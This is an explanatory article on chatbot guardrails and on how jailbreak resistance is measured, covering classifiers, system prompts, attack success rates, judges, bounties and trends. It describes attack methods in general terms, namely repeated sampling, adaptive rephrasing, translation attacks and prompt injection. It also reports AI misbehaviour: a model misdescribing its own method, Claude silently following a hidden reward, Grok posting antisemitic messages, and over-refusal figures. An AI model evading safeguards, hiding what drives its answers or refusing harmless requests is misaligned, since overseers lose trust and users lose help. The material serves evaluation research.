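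### Can a chatbot explain itself?

Users can also ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this after Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. The attribution graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. But Claude told the researchers that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, the method taught in school.

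The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, so a user would have no reason to doubt it. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Its training data contains many explanations written by people, and it can imitate these without access to its own method.

This one example doesn't show how often chatbots misdescribe themselves. Their reports are sometimes related to what happens inside them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey in which researchers added a concept to a model's activations and the model could sometimes name it. Chatbots can also be wrong about what they can do. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra made fewer misleading claims about its abilities than GPT-5.6 Sol.

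A chatbot's explanation is therefore best treated as a guess that the user can test. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to rate a job application, and it replies with a low score and the explanation that the applicant has no degree. The recruiter can add a degree, leave everything else the same and ask again in a new conversation. Replies vary, so she should run each version perhaps 20 times. If the average score hardly changes, the missing degree probably wasn't the main reason. She could then test the applicant's name or age in the same way.

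Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers warn that small changes to the prompt could alter this behaviour. Anyone who can write a closed model's system prompt can run the same test and find out what changed the answer without knowing how the model computed it.

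## What is publicly known about the guardrails?

Outsiders can read a good deal about how developers want their chatbots to behave, but much less about how the guardrails work in a particular case. The guardrails usually have four layers: refusals learned in training, instructions in the system prompt, classifiers, and monitoring of accounts.

| Layer | What developers publish | What they usually withhold |
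|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Descriptions of intended behaviour, some test results | Most training examples and grading instructions |
| System prompt | The full text for some products | The text for other products |
| Classifiers | The subjects they cover, some test results | Thresholds, training examples, error rates in everyday use |
| Account monitoring | General descriptions, reports on some banned users | What triggers a ban, and how often a ban is a mistake |

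### Trained refusals

A developer can train a model to refuse requests by ranking its replies against written rules, instead of asking people which reply is better. Anthropic's rules come from a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the text to rank replies and to create synthetic training data. The constitution contains a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons, but mostly explains principles. It is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude itself (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

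OpenAI wrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules have different levels of authority. Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, apply whatever the user wants. Instructions can override defaults, so a user can set aside the default against abuse by asking ChatGPT to insult him.

Neither document is a reliable guide to what a model will do. OpenAI aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead in the Model Spec, so the current model may not have learned the latest rules. Training can also teach the wrong lesson by accident, and it can't cover every situation. The Model Spec also leaves out the rest of the product, including monitoring and enforcement.

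Training also spreads the rules across billions of weights, so no setting marks where refusals begin. Even the developer has to find the boundary by testing. If OpenAI published all its training examples, outsiders would understand its aims better but would still have to run tests.

### System prompts

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for claude.ai. xAI has published Grok's since May 2025, after one of the unauthorised changes that Chauvin and colleagues counted. In July 2025, the published prompts showed that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it deleted this instruction after the chatbot posted antisemitic messages. The instruction gave outsiders a plausible cause for the messages, although they have no sure way to check that a published prompt is the one in use.

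A system prompt can make a large difference. For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic tested its models on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. It ran the tests first without a system prompt and then with the one for claude.ai. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply to a harmful request and how often it refused a harmless one.

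| Model | Harmful replies, no prompt | Harmful replies, claude.ai | Wrongful refusals, no prompt | Wrongful refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the prompt eliminated about nine in ten harmful replies, but it also caused the model to wrongly refuse about one in 290 harmless requests. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the prompt raised the share that Anthropic judged appropriate from 60% to 94%. Anthropic encourages businesses that use the API to add similar safeguards to their own prompts. If they don't, a person in distress who talks to Claude through their app may get a noticeably worse reply than someone using claude.ai.

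Anthropic produced these figures itself and ran the tests without the classifiers it uses in production. The wrongful refusals in the table therefore don't include harmless requests that a classifier would have blocked, and such blocks caused many of the complaints about Fable 5. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

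### Classifiers and account monitoring

Some classifiers read the text of a conversation. Others read the model's activations, and OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to detect cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. The simplest version is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Suppose three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. The score is:

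0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4

If the threshold is 1, the system flags the request. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Harmful requests are rare, so most of what even a good classifier blocks can be harmless. If 100 of a million biology questions are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful questions and 9,999 harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example in one of its tests, but a classifier that blocked everything would get the same result. Fable 5.1's card also charts how often the classifiers block defensive coding work, which is more useful for ordinary programmers to know. They block it less often than Fable 5's did, but more often than Opus 5's.

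Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company revises a classifier. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow and block, and asked experts for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. At launch this margin was so wide that the company blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model.

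The August update cut these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company doesn't give the earlier rate, so outsiders can't work out how many harmless questions the guardrails still block. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch figure, which was that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. That figure covers every subject, and the rate for biologists would have been very different from the rate for people with everyday requests.

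Anthropic is more specific about some of its cybersecurity rules. Fable 5.1 may look for weaknesses in source code, which a program's owner normally has. It may not look for them in compiled binaries, the form in which companies distribute software, because attackers are more likely to work from binaries. A security researcher can tell from this rule roughly which jobs Fable will refuse, without learning anything about how to get around the classifier.

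Account monitoring is the layer that outsiders know least about. OpenAI and Anthropic both analyse past conversations for misuse and publish reports on some of the people they have banned. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity. OpenAI also monitors for misbehaviour by the model itself, and says this monitoring covers all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. The public generally can't tell how much suspicious activity leads to a ban, or how many banned users had done nothing wrong.

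### One question about a medicine

Anyone who has read the companies' documents would expect every major chatbot to tell a user who asks the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult, which is printed on the packet.

It's harder to predict what happens if the user asks about going above that dose. In a similar case, Askell and colleagues say Claude can give more latitude on maximum doses to someone who is probably a doctor, but should bear in mind that people can pretend to be one. A nurse who mentions her job in a single sentence might get a full answer or a cautious one. Under the Model Spec, a hard rule applies if the reply could contribute to direct physical harm, and teenagers get additional protection. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app prohibit instructions for self-harm, as well as medical information that conflicts with the scientific consensus. A clinical answer to the nurse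 would break neither of these guidelines.

The documents don't specify how much evidence of distress should change the answer, such as whether it's enough for the user to have just written that it's been an awful week. They also don't establish which model will reply. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz describes the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8 at launch as sometimes comically broad. The ibuprofen question could easily have been among them in June. It would be less likely to trigger a switch after August, because the update was meant to help with everyday health questions.

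ChatGPT has also switched models mid-conversation. According to an October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had selected. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a user in distress is unlikely to ask.

The right answer is sometimes debatable. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to tell a user what dose of a drug to inject but then explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly on purpose and flagged many replies of this kind as harmful, including some that discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might well have graded them as harmless.

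### Mapping the limits without breaking them

Outsiders can study guardrails without a jailbreak by asking many questions near the boundary between what a chatbot answers and what it refuses. They often write pairs of similarly worded questions, such as how to kill the mould in a bathroom and how to kill a neighbour's dog. A chatbot that refuses both is probably reacting to the wording. Researchers repeat each question in new conversations, translate it, and sort the replies into full answers, partial answers and refusals. Partial answers have become more important since September 2025, when OpenAI changed the Model Spec to favour "safe completion", in which the model helps with the safe part of a request.

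Writing thousands of such questions by hand would take too long. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then used other models to filter out any that remained harmful. This produced 80,000 questions in ten categories. Of the 32 models they tested, those that were better at refusing harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's figures for the claude.ai prompt show the same trade-off on a much smaller scale. *OR-Bench* may mislabel some questions, because the models that judged them harmless can make the same mistakes as the models being tested.

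A smaller study had clinicians make that judgement. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain, Cantor and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide, which 13 experts sorted into five levels of risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. Gemini was far less likely to give direct answers and often declined harmless questions.

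The chatbots did not distinguish well among the intermediate levels of low, medium and high risk. This is more useful to know than an overall refusal rate, because it shows where the guardrails differed from the experts' judgment. The models are now old, and a test of single questions can't show how a chatbot responds after an hour of conversation.

Wrongful refusals have become so rare in some tests that outsiders need very large samples to measure them. If 300 harmless questions produce no refusals, the true rate could still be about 1%. A researcher would need roughly 12,000 harmless questions per model to reliably distinguish Fable 5.1's rate on claude.ai (0.34%) from Fable 5's (0.59%). Separate results for seven languages would require that many questions in each language.

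Researchers can also test whether a company's models follow its own rules. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few examples each. In OpenAI's own results, newer models comply more often than older ones, though the company acknowledges that a small part of this improvement comes from judging the older models by rules written after their release.

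Outsiders can also compare two products that share the same weights. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent after Anthropic redeployed it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company took only a day to find that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that had reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is good evidence of how much performance programmers lose to the classifiers. People with access to both November versions could repeat the comparison.

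### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53 covers the most extreme risks. Since January 2026, it has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model above the threshold. The company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

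Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company publishes a system card with each major release, although SB 53 doesn't require a release report for models below the 10²⁶ threshold.

Other state laws cover companion chatbots, which maintain something like a personal relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared twelve of these laws and found that all require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Some, including California's, require the operator to post the protocol on its website. Ten also have special protections for minors. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

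Most of the laws apply only to chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several conversations, but five states use broader definitions that could cover an ordinary assistant. California has since added further duties for companion chatbots that children can use. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists a published child safety policy and documented risk assessments among them.

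These laws don't require companies to disclose most of what guardrails do every day. A company can comply with all of them without revealing how often its chatbot wrongly refuses to answer questions about ibuprofen, or whether it does so more often in Hindi than in English.

### How much should companies reveal?

In one of Anthropic's automated tests, an attacking model gets a signal when a classifier has blocked it, and can then go back and try something else. It would learn much faster if it also got the classifier's score. If a change of wording lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.7, the attacker could make more changes like it. The classifier's training examples could be just as useful, since they show which disguises it has learned to recognize and perhaps which it hasn't.

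People who put security first would therefore publish overall test results and the subjects the guardrails cover, but not scores, training examples or the warning signs for suspicious accounts. Those who want more scrutiny would also publish the full system prompts, the classifiers' written rules, and rates of wrongful blocking by topic and language. They would also tell users whenever a weaker model answers.

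The two sides clashed over that last demand in June 2026, when Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less useful for frontier AI development without telling users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Interconnects describes Fable's visible filters as frustrating but legitimate, and mainly criticizes the hidden one.

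Secrecy makes the safeguard harder to evade, because a rival who doesn't know that the answers are worse has no reason to rephrase the question. But an honest researcher who set off the safeguard by mistake could have spent days looking for a fault in her own work. Anthropic dropped the hidden version within two days, which suggests it didn't consider the secrecy essential.

The case for publishing wrongful refusal rates is also strong. Knowing how often Claude refuses harmless questions in Korean would help Korean users and be of very little use to an attacker. Rates of missed harmful requests are more sensitive, since attackers could start with a language that has a high rate. A company could give those rates to auditors under a confidentiality agreement and publish them once it had fixed the problem.

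## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured?

Testers mainly use four measures: the attack success rate on a fixed set of requests, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, the results of public bounties, and monitoring of real use. The attack success rate is the most common, but it depends heavily on the rules of the test, even though it looks like the most precise of the four.

### The attack success rate

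A tester takes a list of prohibited requests, applies one or more kinds of jailbreak to each, and has a judge, usually another model, decide which replies count as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the attack success rate is normally the share of requests for which at least one attempt works. If a tester makes 20 attempts at each of 50 requests, and exactly one attempt works for 30 of the requests and none work for the other 20, the attack success rate is 60%, even though only 3% of the 1,000 attempts succeeded.

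Measuring the share of jailbreak prompts that work takes little effort and is easy to repeat, so it works well for comparing two versions of a system under the same conditions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers reduced the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. This is good evidence that the classifiers stopped most of these prompts, but about 440 still got through, and the figure doesn't show how hard it would be for a determined person to write another that works.

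### Why the number of attempts matters

Since a chatbot's replies vary, an attacker can simply try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt to jailbreak a chatbot independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. A test with one attempt per request would make the same chatbot look almost perfect.

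Chouldechova and colleagues found an unfair comparison of this kind in an earlier study of Llama 2. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. But it used the best of 392 replies to each request for its own attack, and only a single reply for the established one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the result doesn't show that the new attack was better.

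They also gave a small Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, without using any jailbreak. They repeated each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more varied, and 83% of the requests appeared to succeed at least once. The best of the other study's 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model with about as many attempts, though a different judge scored the replies. A new jailbreak should therefore count as effective only if it beats plain repetition.

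The formula is too simple for a set of requests, because some are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of being answered on each attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is 1%, which would give a success rate of 63% after 100 attempts if all requests were alike. The actual rate would be 43%, and more attempts could never raise it above 50%.

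Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences. They make *n* attempts at each request, estimate how the chances of success vary, and predict the rate *R* after a larger number of attempts, *N*:

*R*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *R*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

The exponent α describes how quickly the share of requests that haven't yet succeeded shrinks as attempts increase. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 70% when α is 0.3 and 52% when α is 0.1. In the paper's experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

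### How automated judges mislead

A test can produce 10,000 replies, most of them refusals, so testers use an automated judge to identify the successful jailbreaks. If successes are rare, a judge that is right about 99% of the replies can still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded. If the judge catches all 50 but wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 failures, it reports about 150 successes, and about two-thirds of them are false.

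Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real successes, here one-third. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge flags, here 100%. Repeated attempts make low precision worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, and a tester asks for 100 replies per request, a chatbot that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on about 63% of the requests because at least one reply was wrongly flagged.

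*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier made for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies (its recall), and 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, which may explain part of their poor recall.

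A judge with low recall misses compliant replies, which makes a chatbot look safer than it is. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 replies and the same instructions, and the share they classed as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The three lowest figures came from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, a size researchers often choose because it runs on a single chip. On a second set of 900 replies, one of these small judges found no compliant replies, while human raters estimated the share at about 28% from a small sample. The small judge still agreed with a larger one on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals that both could recognize.

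An error in the other direction appears in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a model also judged how specific and convincing the replies were. For one of the three chatbots, 31 of the 50 final replies just translated the request back into English.

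*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged. The four judges would have scored much better on a full set, which would include easy refusals, but the borderline replies determine an attack's success rate. In one comparison, an attack that relied on a huge number of attempts ranked first, but it fell to last when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes all gave the same wrong answer.

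A judge can even make two equally safe chatbots look different. The expected result is:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which jailbreaks succeed 50% of the time on both chatbots and the judge classifies about 80% of each one's replies correctly. On the first chatbot, the judge detects 76% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Testers therefore need to check a judge separately on each chatbot they compare.

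### When a "success" is useless

Some test questions aren't harmful. In one set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten questions about political activities.

In other cases the model answers the harmful question, but incorrectly. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this using questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. Jailbroken models sometimes wrote out a full solution with faulty reasoning. Accuracy fell about as much for a 405-billion-parameter model as for much smaller ones. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) added a check of whether each step of an answer was correct, and reclassified many apparent jailbreaks as invalid.

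Jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate, and the size of the drop depends on the attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. Its accuracy was normally 74%, but fell to 32% under one type of jailbreak and 49% under another. The researchers warn that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that degrade the answers less.

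Testers also disagree about whether a useless answer should count as a successful jailbreak. Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. This standard makes sense for studying whether a model refuses, but it is a much weaker measure of the danger to the public.

### Why a fixed test goes stale

Once a set of attacks is public, a developer can train its guardrails to recognize them. Anthropic, for example, trained its classifiers partly on text in the style of known jailbreaks. A low attack success rate on an old test may show only that the system recognizes old attacks, while real attackers can study its refusals and try new ones.

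Defences that look strong against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) both report. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. On a small open-weight model, the best attack on each defence succeeded an average of 21.7% of the time when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive.

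### Expert hours

Skilled people adapt as they go, so some testers measure how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models by how much effort experts need to jailbreak them. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

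The number of hours needed to break a model is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it depends on who is attacking and what they ask for. Davies (2025), who leads that team, calls the measure "pretty rough" in *State of Jailbreaks*. His team took about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes to get it to comply with other harmful requests. They broke another model in ten minutes because they already knew a public attack that worked. The measure also includes only the time needed to first find a jailbreak. If someone posts the jailbreak online, others may be able to use it without any skill.

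### Public bounties

A bounty brings in many attackers with different ideas. In Anthropic's first bounty for its prototype classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten prohibited questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions, so reports of such results should include the rate of wrongful refusals.

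In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demo of a system that used the same technique. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Four of them succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. The demo was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

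The total hours can overstate how thorough the testing was. The 339 people spent 3,700 hours in all, or about 11 hours each, and many of them may have tried the same ideas. A well-funded group could have one team work on jailbreaks for months.

Cunningham and colleagues also counted serious flaws per thousand attempts. They called a flaw serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older system (0.019 per thousand) and one in 198,000 on the newest (0.005), after about 1,700 hours of work. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. These results are encouraging, but one flaw is too few to give a reliable rate, and the newest system's true rate could plausibly be as high as the older one's.

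A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak also doesn't prove that none exists. For an intermediate version of the system, bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding one. Experts outside the bounty then found several, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic now runs a standing bounty. Its aims, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, include testing whether the company's monitoring detects attacks.

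### Monitoring real use

Only the developer can see what millions of users do. In December 2025, Anthropic ran its new classifiers on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they flagged 0.05% of requests. That rate suggests the classifiers would rarely interrupt ordinary users. It doesn't show how many of the flagged requests were harmful, or how many harmful requests the classifiers missed.

Monitoring also makes repeated attempts riskier for an attacker, because a developer can ban an account long before it has made a thousand attempts. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their study partly because harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Tests on downloaded weights leave out this protection, so they can overstate how easy the commercial service is to attack. An attacker with many accounts could still get around some of the protection.

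### What to report beside the figure

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot has an attack success rate of 2%. Readers would need at least the following details, with invented examples:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Release 2.3, through the API |
| Date | 10–14 November 2026 |
| Safeguards switched on | System prompt and both classifiers, but no account bans |
| Attempts allowed | Up to 100 for each of 200 requests, by attackers who adapted to refusals |
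| Judge | A classifier with 84% precision and 97% recall on 500 replies labelled by people |
| Severity of the output | Four successes, all with general information found in textbooks |

Without the version and date, nobody can tell whether the result still applies after an update or a newly published attack. Bin Safi also wants testers to publish the judge's exact instructions and the number of replies in each category. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately, because the success rate gives every request the same weight. The rate in the example would still be 2% if the four answers had been working instructions for a weapon.

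## Have guardrails become harder to break?

The best-defended chatbots have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, at least for requests about biological weapons and hacking. Guardrails have improved less on other chatbots and for other subjects, and a new version of a model is sometimes easier to break than the old one.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published jailbreak tests of four leading chatbots, which it identified only by colours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, all four gave harmful replies in 90–100% of cases when researchers used the same simple attacks five times in a row. Some of the questions came from a public test and the rest from the institute, and both an automated judge and human experts graded the replies.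 The chatbots complied less often without an attack, so the guardrails had some effect, but getting past them took very little skill.

Developers have since added more layers of protection, including classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. A public attack worked on the first system, but the expert had to develop a new one for the second.

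This is good evidence that the second system was much better defended, but two systems are too few to establish a general rate of progress. The ten-minute figure depended on one known attack, and if the developer had blocked it, the expert might have needed hours for the first system too. Biology is also one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily.

The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so expert jailbreaks can avoid most of the accuracy loss that researchers have measured with some other attacks.

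The UK AI Security Institute doesn't seem to have repeated the 40-fold comparison in 2026, and its newer results are mixed. In February 2026, it reported that automated search can find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. But in May, its red team needed six hours to get hacking tips from ChatGPT, whereas some requests outside biology had taken ten minutes in 2025. This may mean that strong protection has spread from biology to hacking, although the models and requests were different.

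More capable models are not automatically harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks a system's resistance depends mostly on how much work the company puts into its defences.

### Why ordinary users see something different

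Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are not professional red-teamers. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers 2.2 million real conversations. Most came from the general public, but some came from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and a website where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations.

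Nobody could read that many conversations, so the researchers used software that scores how toxic a text is. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. By this measure, 36,288 jailbreaks succeeded and 73,941 failed, a success rate of about a third.

The researchers then compared about 104,000 of the conversations on measures of complexity, such as length, range of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Successful jailbreaks were slightly longer than ordinary conversations, but most of the other differences were negligible.

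Only one of the six collections had dates covering a long enough period to show changes over time. In that collection, the complexity and toxicity of users' messages changed little, but the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way. The drop was modest. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen reply from after the drop would be less toxic than one from before it about 61% of the time. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

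The study uses toxic language to measure jailbreaks, which is a poor measure of danger. Someone who politely asks how to grow a dangerous virus and gets an answer wouldn't count as having jailbroken the chatbot, but someone who swears at it and gets sworn at in return might. The study is therefore better evidence that chatbots became less abusive than that they became harder to misuse.

The drop in toxicity came almost a year before the institute's 2024 tests, in which simple attacks still worked nearly every time. These results are compatible because experts put much more effort into an attack than ordinary users do. Suppose an update cuts the chance that an attempt works from 5% to 0.5%. People who try once will succeed a tenth as often, but an expert who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Experts also learn from refusals that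 make many ordinary users give up.

Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and they doubt that attackers and defenders are in an endless arms race. But they acknowledge that ordinary users could copy a more sophisticated jailbreak once a researcher has published it. This seriously weakens the optimistic view, because pasting a prompt from a forum takes no skill, even if the prompt was hard to devise.

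### Three versions of Claude

Guardrails can also get weaker from one version to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. An open-weight model without refusals served as the attacker.

The study used four kinds of attack. In two, which were adaptive, the attacker revised its request after a refusal. The third, a one-shot attack, reworded the request only once. The fourth disguised the request in a fixed way.

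An automated scorer flagged likely successes, and five models from five companies then judged them. Franco counted a reply as harmful only if at least four of the five agreed. Of 6,840 flagged attempts, GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The first version of Franco's paper, from June 2026, covered two models and relied on a majority vote of three judges. One of those judges had confirmed almost everything it was shown, and Franco replaced the panel.

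The new panel confirmed 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The similar totals for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are not evidence of similar resistance, because Opus 4.8 faced all four kinds of attack in 66,954 attempts, while Fable 5.1 faced only two kinds in 15,652. Nearly 47,000 of the attempts on Opus 4.8 used fixed disguises, which succeeded only 80 times.

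The only fair comparison uses the two attacks that all three models faced, one adaptive and the other one-shot, with the same 7,826 requests for each. Dividing each total by the number of attempts would still be unfair, because the many failed disguises would lower the rate for Opus 4.8.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, all attacks | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |
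| Attempts, all attacks | 66,954 | 66,374 | 15,652 |
| Harmful replies, shared attacks | 902 | 426 | 1,282 |
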